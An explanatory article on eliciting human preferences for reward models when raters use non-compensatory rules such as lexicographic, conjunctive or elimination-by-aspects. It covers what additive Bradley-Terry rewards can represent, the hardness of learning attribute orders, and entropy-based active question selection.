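# Active elicitation of human preferences when raters use non-compensatory decision rules

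## Comparisons, reward models and the rules raters use

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they want. Market researchers use it to forecast which cars or cameras people will buy. AI developers use it to train assistants. They show a person two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a model to many such judgements. Elicitation is active when the developer, or a program, picks each new question based on the answers so far.

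Most methods for building a preference model from people's responses assume that a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. People often use simpler or stricter rules. Someone looking for a flat, for example, may reject everything above a certain rent, however good the view. If the people who judge an assistant's answers do the same, a developer needs to know how to find out which rule they use, and whether a model that assumes trade-offs can learn anything true from their judgments.

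### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A rater is a person whose choices or approvals a system learns from. An attribute is a property on which options differ, such as correctness or brand. An aspect is one level of an attribute, such as "hybrid engine", which an option either has or lacks. A profile is an option written as a list of its attributes.

Suppose an assistant's answers differ only in whether they are harmless, correct and short. Each answer has a three-digit profile that records these properties in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, 100 is harmless but wrong and long, while 011 is correct and short but harmful. There are eight possible profiles, from 000 to 111.

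A reward model is a function that scores options, and that developers then use to train or steer a system. The simplest kind is an additive utility model, which gives each attribute a weight and adds up the weights of whatever the answer has:

r = w₁ × harmless + w₂ × correct + w₃ × short

With weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, the answer 100 scores 2 and the answer 011 scores 1.5. Nobody observes these scores, only choices, so the developer needs a link between the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference of their scores:

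P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Here the difference is 0.5, so the rater should pick 100 about 62% of the time. If the weight on correctness is raised to 2, the scores become 2 and 2.5, and the figure drops to 38%. The model thus allows trade-offs in which a harmful answer is chosen more often than a harmless one because it is correct and short.

Additivity and the Bradley-Terry link are separate assumptions. Reward models for language models usually compute the score with a neural network that takes the whole text as input, without a list of attributes. They still use the Bradley-Terry link, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default objective for learning rewards from pairwise preferences.

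Maximum likelihood fitting looks for the weights that make the rater's actual choices most probable. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the rater picked. With the first set of weights above, the loss is 0.47 if the rater picks 100 and 0.97 if they pick 011. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the binary logit model of economic choice.

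The comparisons a rater sees determine which weights the data can identify. Suppose a rater compares 100 with 011 ten times and picks 100 seven times. The likelihood peaks wherever w₁ − w₂ − w₃ equals ln(7/3), or about 0.85. This single equation doesn't determine the three weights, since 2, 1 and 0.15 satisfy it and so do 5, 3 and 1.15. To isolate the weight on harmlessness, the developer would have to ask about a pair like 110 and 010, which differ only in that attribute. No comparison can identify the absolute level of the scores, because adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that pairwise data therefore identify only relative rewards.

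When a rater chooses each of two answers about equally often, the Bradley-Terry model always assigns them nearly equal scores. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) raises another possibility, that the answers may differ greatly but the evidence takes effort to find, as when the harmful line sits deep in a long reply. If attention filters every comparison equally, it only rescales the reward, but fitting a single reward generally fails when attention varies from one comparison to another.

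### Rules for choosing between answers

A lexicographic rater chooses by the most important attribute and looks at the next only if the options tie. If the attributes in order of importance are harmless, correct and short, this rater picks 100 (harmless, but incorrect and not short) over 011 (correct and short, but not harmless) after reading only the first digit. The rater ranks the eight answers in descending numerical order: 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001, 000.

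Take-the-best works in much the same way but began as a theory of guessing. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, asked how a person might judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If the person has heard of only one of them, they pick that one. Otherwise they go through clues from most to least reliable and decide by the first that separates the two cities. One clue was whether a city had a football team in the top division. Among pairs where only one city had such a team, that city was the larger 87% of the time. A rater could use the same procedure to guess which answer an expert would endorse. Given the same order of attributes, take-the-best and the lexicographic rule pick the same winner from any pair in the example. However, take-the-best ranks attributes by how well they predict some outside fact, while a lexicographic rater ranks them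 by how much they matter.

In Tversky's (1972) *Elimination by aspects*, the order in which a person considers aspects can change from one occasion to the next. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) describe the steps in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. The person considers only aspects that some but not all of the remaining options have, draws one of these aspects with probability proportional to its importance, and drops every option that lacks it. The person repeats this until one option is left.

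For example, a rater might choose among the answers 100, 011 and 110, where the digits show whether an answer is harmless, correct and short, and these properties have importance 3, 2 and 1. Half the time the rater draws harmless first, which removes 011, and 110 then beats 100 because it is correct. A third of the time the rater draws correct first, which removes 100. The next draw is then between harmless and short, at odds of three to one, so 110 wins three times in four. One time in six the rater draws short first, and 011 wins. Overall, 110 wins 75% of the time, 011 wins 25%, and 100 never wins, because 110 is harmless too, and also correct. A Bradley-Terry rater, by contrast, would sometimes pick 100 over 110.

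Tallying is the simplest rule. The rater counts every attribute equally and chooses the option that more attributes favour. A rater who tallies picks 011 over 100 because two attributes favour the first and only one favours the second. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared tallying with take-the-best in their simulations, and their example likewise has one city favoured by the best cue and the other by more cues.

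### Rules for approving an answer

Sometimes the rater sees one profile at a time and says yes or no. Market researchers call this case consideration, where the rater says whether they would consider buying the product at all. *Essays on Modeling and Measurement of Consumers' Decision Strategies* (Dzyabura, 2012) defines the main rules for this case.

A conjunctive rater accepts an option only if every required attribute is at an acceptable level. A rater who requires options to be both harmless and correct accepts 110 and 111 and rejects the other six, including 101. A disjunctive rater needs only one attribute to be acceptable. If being either harmless or correct is enough, the rater rejects only 001 and 000.

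A disjunction of conjunctions combines the two. The rater has several complete sets of requirements and accepts any option that meets at least one. "Harmless and correct, or harmless and short" accepts 111, 110 and 101, so this rater will accept a wrong answer if it is harmless and short. Dzyabura arrived at this form partly through interviews with 38 car buyers. One wanted good styling, a roomy interior and excellent mileage, but also liked "hotrods", which tend to lack both the room and the mileage.

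Each of the 256 ways to approve or reject the eight answers in the example matches some disjunction of conjunctions, if requirements such as "not short" are allowed. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a rater uses such a rule, so Dzyabura restricts the search to simple rules.

### Heuristic and non-compensatory are different things

A rule is compensatory if strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another. It is non-compensatory if there are weaknesses that no strength elsewhere can make up for. The lexicographic rule, take-the-best and the conjunctive rule are non-compensatory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that take-the-best violates an axiom of classical choice theory, under which enough of the lesser goods must eventually outweigh the greater one. Elimination by aspects is also non-compensatory, since it draws an aspect at random and eliminates any option that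 lacks it, whatever else the option offers.

Disjunctive rules fit the definition less clearly. In the example above, a correct answer passes even if it is harmful, which looks like compensation. Researchers still class these rules as non-compensatory, and Dzyabura treats the disjunctive rule as a mirror image of the conjunctive one, since a single acceptable aspect is enough for an option to pass, whatever its other faults. Disjunctions of conjunctions have the same ambiguity, though the version above never accepts a harmful answer.

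Tallying is compensatory. For example, the answer 011 is harmful, but its two merits make up for that. Tallying is also a textbook heuristic, meaning a shortcut that ignores part of the information, in this case how much each attribute matters. So a heuristic can be compensatory. A rater can also apply a non-compensatory rule without taking a shortcut, for instance by reading the whole answer carefully and then rejecting it on principle because it is harmful.

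### Why people decide this way

The classic explanation for why people use non-compensatory rules is that they take less effort. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) measured a strategy's effort by counting its elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. They ran ten strategies on randomly generated problems with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. They scored accuracy from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for choosing the option with the highest weighted sum. When the weights were very unequal, the lexicographic rule scored about 0.9 and took about 40% of the effort of calculating every option's weighted sum.

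Time pressure strengthened the case for shortcuts. With a limit of 50 steps, the weighted sum's score fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one of the settings, because time ran out before it had processed all the options. The score for elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. However, no shortcut was best in every setting, and Payne and colleagues concluded that a sensible decision maker would switch between them. A rater's rule may therefore vary with the task and the deadline rather than being a lasting trait.

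The number of options also affects which rule people use. Dzyabura reports that American car buyers faced more than 350 combinations of make and model and typically considered fewer than ten. With that many options, people first screen by a few requirements, then weigh up what remains. Payne and colleagues included a strategy of this kind, elimination followed by a weighted sum, because earlier studies had found people using it. A rater comparing two answers has no large set to narrow down. Long technical answers and a quota to meet might still lead raters to screen by a few requirements, but this is a guess, since Payne and colleagues did not study people rating text.

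The effort explanation assumes that the rater has an additive utility and uses the rule to approximate it with less effort. In those simulations, a choice counts as accurate if it agrees with the weighted sum. *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* likewise takes the true preferences to be linear, and finds that a fixed-order version of elimination by aspects does well over a range of conditions. Dzyabura does not tie the rules to utility in this way. A shopper may skip all the cheap models because a good one is too unlikely to be worth the search, but would still buy an excellent cheap one if somebody pointed it out.

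A rater who always rejects harmful answers may have at least two reasons for doing so. The rater may be using harm as a quick proxy for low quality, and on reflection would accept a slightly harmful answer. Or the rater may believe that no harm is acceptable, even on reflection. The rater's choices would look identical in both cases, but a developer should want to recover different preferences from them.

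### Uncertainty about a rule, in bits

To choose questions well, a developer needs to measure how much uncertainty remains about which rule a rater uses. The standard measure is entropy. If the candidate rules have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. It is zero when one rule is certain and largest when all the candidates are equally likely.

Suppose the developer knows that a rater is conjunctive and requires harmlessness, but not whether the rater also requires correctness, brevity or both. That leaves four candidate rules. If each has probability 1/4, the entropy is 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. If the developer shows the rater 110, an answer that is harmless and correct but not brief, the rater will reject it if they require brevity and accept it otherwise. Either response leaves two candidate rules and 1 bit of entropy. Showing 011 instead would leave the entropy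 at 2 bits, because the rater would reject a harmful answer under all four rules.

The value of the next question depends on the rater's last answer. If the rater accepted 110, then 100 is a good follow-up because it separates "harmless only" from "harmless and correct". If the rater rejected 110, both remaining rules require brevity and so reject 100, which means asking about it cannot separate them. Active elicitation can use earlier answers to choose the next question, unlike a fixed or random questionnaire. This example is too small to show a gain, since 101 is a good second question in either case and a fixed list of 110 and 101 does just as well. Any benefit has to come from larger problems.

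### Three goals that look alike

"Learning a rater's preferences" can mean recovering the rule the rater follows, predicting the rater's choices, or recovering the weights of a reward model. Researchers in this area easily shift between these goals, but achieving one does not guarantee achieving the others.

Prediction requires the least knowledge of the rater's rule. A crude model of the earlier lexicographic rater might learn only that harmless answers beat harmful ones, and guess when both answers are harmless or both are harmful. The eight answers form 28 pairs, of which 16 differ in harmlessness. The model predicts those 16 correctly and, on average, half of the other 12, for an accuracy of 79%, even though it has learned nothing about how the rater ranks correctness and brevity.

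A model can predict every choice a rater makes without identifying the rule the rater uses. Dzyabura notes that yes-or-no approvals cannot distinguish take-the-best, the lexicographic rule or elimination by aspects from a conjunctive rule. A rater who approves only 110 and 111 might check harmlessness and correctness together, or might reject the harmful answers first and then the wrong ones. Asking the rater to choose between 101 and 011 could distinguish the rules. A lexicographic rater who puts harmlessness first picks 101, while a conjunctive rule that requires both harmlessness and correctness rejects both answers and gives no reason to prefer either. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, make a related criticism of flexible models. A neural network may reproduce the choices of someone who uses a simple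 threshold without revealing that the person used one.

Weights are even harder to find, because there may be no true ones. Additive scores can reproduce some of these rules but not others. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 and weights of 9, 3 and 1 both rank the eight answers exactly as the lexicographic rater does, so both models give the higher score to the preferred answer in all 28 pairs. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model gives 100 a 73% chance of being preferred to 011, and the second gives it more than 99%. An assistant trained against the first score loses 1 point by replacing a harmless answer that is wrong and long with a harmful one that is correct and short, while an assistant trained against the second loses 5.

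## What an additive reward can and cannot represent

Infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the lexicographic rater's choices, including 4, 2 and 1 and 9, 3 and 1. Over yes-or-no attributes, an additive score ranks options lexicographically if and only if each attribute's weight exceeds the sum of the weights on all lower-ranked attributes. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2007) proves a more general version and credits Martignon and Hoffrage with showing in 2002 that the condition is sufficient in the yes-or-no case.

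An additive reward always scores the lexicographic winner higher if each attribute's weight is larger than the sum of the weights of all less important attributes. When two answers differ, the one that has the most important attribute on which they differ gains that attribute's weight, and the other can gain at most the sum of the weights below it. The condition is also necessary. If some weight is no larger than the sum below it, an answer that has only that attribute scores no higher than an answer that has only the less important ones, all of them, yet the lexicographic rater picks the first.

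The weights 4, 2 and 1 meet the condition, since 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. The weights 2, 1 and 0.5 also meet it. Raising the weight on correctness in the second set from 1 to 2 breaks the condition, and the harmful answer 011 then scores higher than 100, by 2.5 to 2.

A lexicographic rater's choices therefore fix the order of the weights but constrain their sizes very little. Weights of 1.1, 1 and 0.05 pass the test, and so do weights of 1,000, 1 and 0.05. The choices give a developer no basis for concluding that harmlessness matters slightly more than correctness, as the first set suggests, or a thousand times more, as the second suggests. There is a minimum ratio between the largest and smallest weights, and it roughly doubles with every attribute added. With 53 yes-or-no attributes, as many as the aspects in one survey of car buyers, the largest weight must be more than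 10¹⁵ times the smallest.

When attributes have more than two levels, each weight multiplied by the smallest step between levels of its attribute must exceed the sum of the later weights, each multiplied by the full range of its attribute. In Kohli and Jedidi's example, levels are coded 0, 10 and 99. The smallest step is 10 and the range is 99, so each weight must be more than 9.9 times the sum of the later weights. Clock time has the same structure, since an hour is longer than any combination of minutes and seconds that can appear after it.

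### What happens when the rater makes mistakes

The sizes of the weights matter once choices are noisy. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the answer 100 scores 1 point more than 011 and 4 points more than 000, so under the Bradley-Terry model the rater picks it about 73% of the time against 011 and 98% of the time against 000.

A lexicographic rater has no reason to find either comparison harder, because in both the rater checks harmlessness, sees that only one answer has it, and stops. If this rater errs on one comparison in ten, whatever the pair, 100 wins 90% of the time in both. No positive weights can match this, because equal probabilities require equal differences in score. That would require w₁ − w₂ − w₃ = w₁, so w₂ + w₃ would have to be 0.

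Suppose a developer fits Bradley-Terry weights to this rater anyway, showing all 28 pairs equally often. Maximum likelihood gives weights of about 2.65, 1.41 and 0.72. These pass the test above, so the developer learns the right order. But the model predicts a 63% chance that the rater chooses 100 over 011 and a 93% chance that the rater chooses 100 over 000. The true probability is 90% in both cases.

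A different mix of questions gives different weights, and some mixes give badly wrong ones. Suppose the developer tries to isolate each weight by comparing 100, 010 and 001 with 000. The lexicographic rater chooses the better answer 90% of the time in each comparison, so all three weights come out at ln 9, or about 2.2. The model fits these data perfectly, but it gives 011 a score of 4.4 and 100 a score of 2.2. It therefore predicts that a rater comparing those two will choose 011, the harmful answer, 90% of the time, when the rater actually chooses it 10% of the time.

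A constant lapse rate is a simplification. Raters may well lapse more often when every attribute except the top one favors the other option, and their choices would then look more like the Bradley-Terry pattern. The developer can check this only by repeating some comparisons, including ones where the attributes conflict.

Elimination by aspects produces a third pattern. If the three properties have importance 3, 2 and 1, the rater picks 100 over 010 three times in five and 100 over 011 half the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the 3-to-2 odds imply that w₁ − w₂ is about 0.41, and the even split implies that w₁ − w₂ − w₃ is 0, so w₃ must also be about 0.41. The model then predicts that the rater picks 001 over 000 only 60% of the time. The rater actually picks 001 every time, because the two differ only in brevity. By contrast, an additive reward with equal weights reproduces tallying exactly, as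 long as the rater is consistent.

### Lexicographic raters and steep additive ones

Even where suitable weights exist, a fitting method may not find them. Kohli and Jedidi simulated lexicographic raters, flipped 5% or 20% of their comparisons, and fitted additive weights with a standard method that minimises the total amount by which the scores contradict the choices. In most runs the method gave non-zero weight to only one attribute, and it never did so for more than two. For raters who used the standard lexicographic rule, with 5% of answers flipped, it reproduced between 50% and 89% of the comparisons, depending on the number of attributes and profiles. A procedure that searched directly for an order of attributes reproduced 91% to 95%. Additive weights could have done equally well, so the fitting method caused the shortfall.

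Kohli and Jedidi also asked 69 MBA students to rate 16 laptops that differed in price, memory, brand, processor and hard drive. They classed 14 students as lexicographic in the standard sense. Looser versions of the rule fitted another 32. Most of these 32 treated some levels of an attribute as tied, such as the brands Dell and Compaq. A few switched back and forth between attributes, for example by putting Dell first, then looking at price, then preferring Compaq to an unbranded machine. An additive model fitted the other 23 students better than any of these lexicographic rules.

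Kohli and Jedidi found that two-thirds of the students used some lexicographic rule, but their results show only that these students' choices are compatible with one. They classed a student as lexicographic unless the additive model fitted significantly better, and 16 laptops yield only 120 pairs per student. A student who used an additive rule with steep weights would also be classed as lexicographic. For the 46 students in the lexicographic group, the lexicographic and additive models predicted laptops left out of the fit about equally well, with average rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.77.

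Even the order of fitted weights can differ from the order of a rater's priorities. For the 28 students whose rule allowed ties between levels, Kohli and Jedidi ranked the attributes by their importance in an ordinary regression and then applied that order lexicographically. The average rank correlation with the students' own ratings was 0.65, compared with 0.88 for the order that the direct search found.

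Widening the range of options can distinguish a lexicographic rater from a steep additive one. Suppose an additive rater gives 4 points for harmlessness, 2 for correctness, 1 for brevity and 2 for citing sources. A harmful answer that is correct, short and sourced then scores 5 and beats an answer that is only harmless, which scores 4. A lexicographic rater who puts harmlessness first would still choose the harmless answer.

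### Attributes on a continuous scale

Suppose quality and brevity can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the rater looks at brevity only when quality ties. No real-valued score, additive or not, can represent this rater's preferences. Kohli and Jedidi trace this result back at least to Debreu in 1954.

Suppose such a score existed. At each level of quality, the rater prefers the briefest answer to the longest, so there must be a gap between their scores. The gaps for different levels cannot overlap, because every higher-quality answer must outscore every lower-quality one. Each gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each level of quality must have a different fraction. This is impossible if quality is continuous, because a continuous scale has too many levels to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with the fractions. The score therefore cannot exist.

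Questionnaires and computers use finitely many levels, and over finitely many options a suitable score always exists, but it may need very unequal weights. If quality moves in steps of 0.001 and brevity ranges from 0 to 1, the weight on quality must be more than 1,000 times the weight on brevity. Halving the step doubles the required ratio. If the ratio is too small, an answer of slightly lower quality will outscore a better one if it is brief enough.

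That may be closer to how people behave, since few raters would let a hair's breadth of quality settle the matter. But a rater who ignores small differences runs into another problem. Take three answers with (quality, brevity) of (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and a rater who ignores differences in quality of 1 or less:

- Between (0, 2) and (1, 1), the rater ignores the difference in quality and picks (0, 2) because it is briefer.
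- Between (1, 1) and (2, 0), the rater picks (1, 1) for the same reason.
- Between (2, 0) and (0, 2), the difference in quality is 2, so the rater picks (2, 0).

The choices form a cycle, so no single score can represent them. Each answer would need a higher score than the next, and the last would need a higher score than the first. If a developer shows the three pairs equally often, each answer wins as often as it loses, and Bradley-Terry fitting gives all three the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance for each answer in every pair, even though the rater's choices are perfectly predictable.

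Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) construct a noisy cycle of the same kind in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, using a model with several ranked rewards and a tolerance on each. They state that each preference in the cycle has a probability above one half, but their formula gives about 0.48 for two of the three, with 0.42 for the opposite preference and the rest for no preference. The argument still holds because each option in the cycle is more likely to win than to lose against the next, and a single reward with one tolerance can never produce that pattern.

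### Requirements

Conjunctive rules look easier to represent, because an additive score with a cut-off reproduces the approvals exactly. Dzyabura writes the rule as a count of the attributes at an acceptable level. A conjunctive rater approves when the count equals the number of attributes, and a disjunctive rater approves when it is at least one. If the required count is somewhere in between, such as any two out of three, marketing researchers call the rule subset conjunctive.

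For a rater who requires harmlessness and correctness and ignores brevity, weights of 1, 1 and 0 with a cut-off of 2 give the right approvals. So do weights of 5, 1 and 0, or 1, 5 and 0, with a cut-off of 5.5. A conjunctive rater's approvals therefore do not show which weight is larger, although a lexicographic rater's comparisons show at least that much.

The additive form fails if the developer wants the score to describe preferences as well as approvals. Let the first digit now show only whether an answer is harmless, and the second only whether it is correct. Suppose a rater can use only answers that meet both requirements, and so prefers 11 to 01 but is indifferent between 10 and 00. In an additive model, the two answers in each pair differ in score by the weight on harmlessness. That weight would have to be positive to match the preference but zero to match the indifference.

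An additive model fitted to such a rater will underestimate some preferences and overestimate others. Suppose the rater picks 11 over each of the other three answers 90% of the time and chooses at random between any two of the others. If the developer shows all six pairs equally often, maximum likelihood gives both attributes a weight of about 0.93. The model then predicts that the rater will pick 11 over 01 72% of the time, when the actual rate is 90%, and 10 over 00 also 72% of the time, when the actual rate is 50%. An assistant trained on this reward would receive 0.93 points for turning a harmful, wrong answer into a harmless, wrong one, a change this rater does not value at all.

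Here, only the additive form prevents the reward from representing the rater's preferences. A reward that gives points only when an answer is both harmless and correct, such as r = c × harmless × correct, can represent them, and a neural network could in principle learn such a product from enough comparisons. However, no network that outputs a single score can learn the cycle above, regardless of its size.

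### Alternative sets of requirements

Some disjunctions of conjunctions defeat any additive score with a cut-off. Suppose a car buyer will consider a sedan if it is a hybrid, or a crossover if it runs on petrol, and nothing else. Write s, c, h and p for the points that an additive model gives to sedan, crossover, hybrid and petrol, and T for the cut-off. The two acceptable cars require

s + h ≥ T and c + p ≥ T,

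so s + c + h + p must be at least 2T. The two unacceptable cars require

s + p < T and c + h < T,

so the same total must be less than 2T. No choice of points or cut-off can satisfy both.

An additive score can represent other rules of this form. For example, "harmless and correct, or harmless and short" fits weights of 2, 1 and 1 with a cut-off of 3. An additive score with a cut-off can reproduce 104 of the 256 ways to approve or reject the eight answers. It always fails when an aspect helps one option and hurts another, as the hybrid engine does for this buyer. With four attributes, it can fail even when every aspect only helps. If a rater accepts answers that are harmless and correct, or short and sourced, but rejects those that are only harmless and short or only correct and sourced, the sums contradict each other as they do for the cars.

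It can be hard to tell from people's descriptions of their rules whether an additive score can represent them. In Dzyabura's interviews about handheld satellite navigation devices, a respondent might accept a black-and-white screen on a small device with high resolution, but insist on colour for a large one. Dzyabura writes this as "black-and-white, small and high-resolution, or colour and large". Taken literally, the formula rejects a small device with a colour screen, and no additive score with a cut-off can represent it. If the respondent would accept a small colour device, which seems more likely, an additive score can represent the rule. One more question, about a small colour device, would show which rule the respondent uses.

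### What approvals hide and comparisons reveal

From an approval, the developer learns only which side of a cut-off an option falls on, not how the options on either side are ordered. Approvals therefore cannot distinguish a conjunctive rule from a lexicographic one, or show which attribute a lexicographic rater puts first. Suppose a lexicographic rater puts brevity last and approves the two best of the eight answers. Those are 111 and 110, whichever of the other two attributes comes first. An additive rater with weights of 5, 1 and 0 and a cut-off of 5.5 approves the same two.

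The rater who puts harmlessness first picks 100 over 010, and the one who puts correctness first picks 010, so this comparison reveals which order each of them uses. The additive rater also picks 100, so the comparison cannot distinguish that rater from the one who puts harmlessness first.

Comparisons don't show where a rater's cut-off for acceptable answers lies, because a rater who finds both answers unacceptable can still say which is worse. A developer who needs to know which answers a rater would refuse outright also has to ask whether each answer is acceptable.

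### Finding the order of attributes

If a rater is lexicographic, the developer could look for the order of attributes directly instead of fitting weights. This is easy when the answers are consistent. Suppose a rater prefers 010 to 001, 100 to 010, 101 to 010, and 111 to 100. Harmlessness contradicts none of these choices, so it goes first. It also decides two of them (100 over 010 and 101 over 010), which the developer can now set aside. Correctness agrees with both remaining choices and brevity contradicts one, so correctness goes second.

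Schmitt and Martignon (2006) prove in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* that this greedy procedure always finds an order that fits every answer, if one exists. Take-the-best can miss such an order because it ranks attributes only once, by how often each predicts the right answer when the options differ on it. In this example, brevity predicts the right answer in two of three such comparisons and correctness in two of four, so take-the-best puts brevity second and gets 010 against 001 wrong.

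Inconsistent answers make the problem much harder. Schmitt and Martignon prove that finding the order with the fewest contradictions is NP-complete, so there is probably no method whose running time stays manageable as the number of attributes grows. The proof starts from a known hard problem called vertex cover, which is to choose the fewest towns on a map so that every road has a chosen town at one end or the other. Each town becomes an attribute, and one extra attribute is added. The rater makes one choice for each town, which fits only if the extra attribute ranks above that town, and one for each road, which fits only if at least one of its two towns ranks above the extra attribute. Ranking a town above the extra attribute therefore adds one contradiction, but every road needs such a town for its choice to fit. Finding the order with the fewest contradictions would therefore reveal the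 smallest set of towns.

Schmitt and Martignon also show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee to keep the number of contradictions within a fixed multiple of the minimum. For the greedy procedure, they guarantee only that it produces at most n times as many contradictions as the best order, where n is the number of attributes. The difficulty is computational rather than a lack of data, since the number of comparisons a learner needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

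The hardness results matter little for most surveys, which have only a handful of attributes. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, find the best order by solving the problem for every subset of attributes and reusing the solutions. With ten attributes, this means solving 1,024 subsets instead of checking more than 3.6 million orders. In their simulations, with ten attributes of five levels each and 15% of the answers flipped, this exact method predicted new choices best. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly reshuffles the best orders found so far, came within 1% of it, and the greedy procedure came last.

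The order in which attributes matter may depend on the options. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) describe a traveller who would always rather leave now than next month. If she has to wait, the means of transport matters next and then the city. If she leaves now, she judges city and transport together. Such preferences form a tree, in which the value of one attribute determines what the person looks at next. For the car buyer who accepts only hybrid sedans and petrol crossovers, the tree also has to treat two attributes together, body type and fuel. With body type alone at the top, it would rank every sedan above every crossover, or the reverse, and so put an unacceptable car above an acceptable one.

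Fargier and colleagues learn from records of what people bought, without comparisons, and look for the order that places the purchased items as high as possible on average. They show that the number of purchases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. They also prove that a computer can efficiently find the best fit for an ordinary lexicographic order, without branches. This goal is much easier than minimising contradictions because, when attributes are yes-or-no, an item's place in a lexicographic order works like a binary number, so the best order starts with the attribute on which buyers agree most and works down. The method relies on the strong assumption that people are more likely to buy an item the higher it stands in their true ranking. If a shop stocks hardly any petrol cars, its sales records will make "hybrid" look like the first thing that buyers care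 about.

### Recovering weights when the rater really is additive

The opposite case is a rater whose utility is a weighted sum. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) analyzes how many comparisons a learner needs to predict such a rater's choices, and how many to recover the weights. It assumes the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

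A passive learner does not choose which pairs the rater compares. If the rater makes no mistakes, the number of comparisons this learner needs to predict choices grows in proportion to the number of attributes and to 1/ε, where ε is the error rate the learner will accept. But the learner may be unable to recover the weights. If one option in every pair is better on every attribute, all non-negative weights predict the same choices, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

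A rater's mistakes can help identify the weights. If the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of mistakes depends on how far apart two scores are, so maximum likelihood recovers the weights as long as the pairs vary enough in every direction. But this works only if the noise has the assumed form. The developer who gave three equal weights to a lexicographic rater relied on the frequency of mistakes and was misled, because that rater's mistakes had nothing to do with differences in score.

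An active learner, which can construct any pair, does far better. Suppose quality has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w. The learner offers a choice between 0.5 more quality and 0.5 more brevity. If the rater chooses quality, w is above 0.5. The learner then offers 0.25 more quality or 0.75 more brevity, and if the rater chooses quality again, w is above 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow w to an interval about 0.001 wide. Ge and colleagues extend this to m attributes and show that the number of questions grows as m log(√m/ε), where ε is now the permitted error in the weights.

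If the rater makes mistakes, the learner repeats each question and takes the majority answer. Near a tie, this takes many repetitions because the answers are almost random. The number of repetitions grows as 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of a correct answer when the weights are off by about the permitted error. With three attributes, a permitted error of 0.1 and the Bradley-Terry link, that factor is already about 3,200. No human rater would tolerate that much repetition, though a developer could spread the questions over many raters if they all had the same weights.

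These guarantees depend on being able to vary attributes by any amount. Three yes-or-no attributes allow only 13 distinct kinds of comparison. A rater who makes no mistakes would answer all 13 the same way with weights of 4, 2 and 1 as with weights of 9, 3 and 1, so the developer cannot distinguish the two sets of weights even by choosing every question.

The guarantees also depend on the rater being additive. Suppose the halving procedure is used with a lexicographic rater who puts quality first. The rater always chooses the higher-quality answer, however small the difference in quality and however much shorter the other answer is. The estimate of w rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1, and the weight on brevity shrinks towards 0. None of the rater's choices contradicts the additive model, so the procedure gives no warning. The final reward ranks almost every pair correctly but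 gives brevity almost no weight, even though the rater always prefers the shorter of two equally good answers.

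## How a question is chosen to reduce uncertainty about a rule

The halving procedure assumes that raters use an additive rule. A developer who suspects that raters use other rules can list the candidate rules, give each a probability, and ask the questions that best distinguish between them.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, gave the usual way to score such questions. He combined Shannon's entropy with the experimenter's prior probabilities to measure how much an experiment adds to what the experimenter knows. *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I* sets out to measure information without assigning probabilities to hypotheses, though it reports Lindley's opinion that such a theory would seem to need them. Entropy is the most common choice of measure, but Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical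 Experiment*, still found no universal agreement on what qualifies as a measure of information.

### The loop

The developer starts with a prior probability P(r) for each candidate rule r. A rule with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the rater answers. The developer also needs a likelihood P(a | r), the chance that a rater who uses rule r gives answer a to the question. The likelihood accounts for raters' mistakes. If lexicographic raters err on one comparison in ten, the answer their rule gives has a likelihood of 0.9 and the other answer has a likelihood of 0.1.

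Each round then has four steps:

1. For every question in the pool and every possible answer to it, compute the posterior probability of each rule, P(r | a) = P(r) P(a | r) / P(a). Here P(a) is the overall chance of the answer, averaged over the rules.
2. Compute the entropy of each posterior, and average over the answers, weighting each by P(a). The result is the question's expected posterior entropy.
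3. Ask the question for which this is lowest.
4. Take the posterior after the rater's actual answer as the new prior, and start again.

The present entropy is the same for every question, so minimising expected posterior entropy is the same as maximising information gain, the difference between the two. Written out, the gain is

Σ P(r) P(a | r) log₂ [P(r | a) / P(r)],

summed over all rules and answers. By Bayes' theorem, P(r | a) / P(r) equals P(a | r) / P(a). Putting the second ratio in place of the first gives

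information gain = H(answer) − Σ P(r) H(answer | r).

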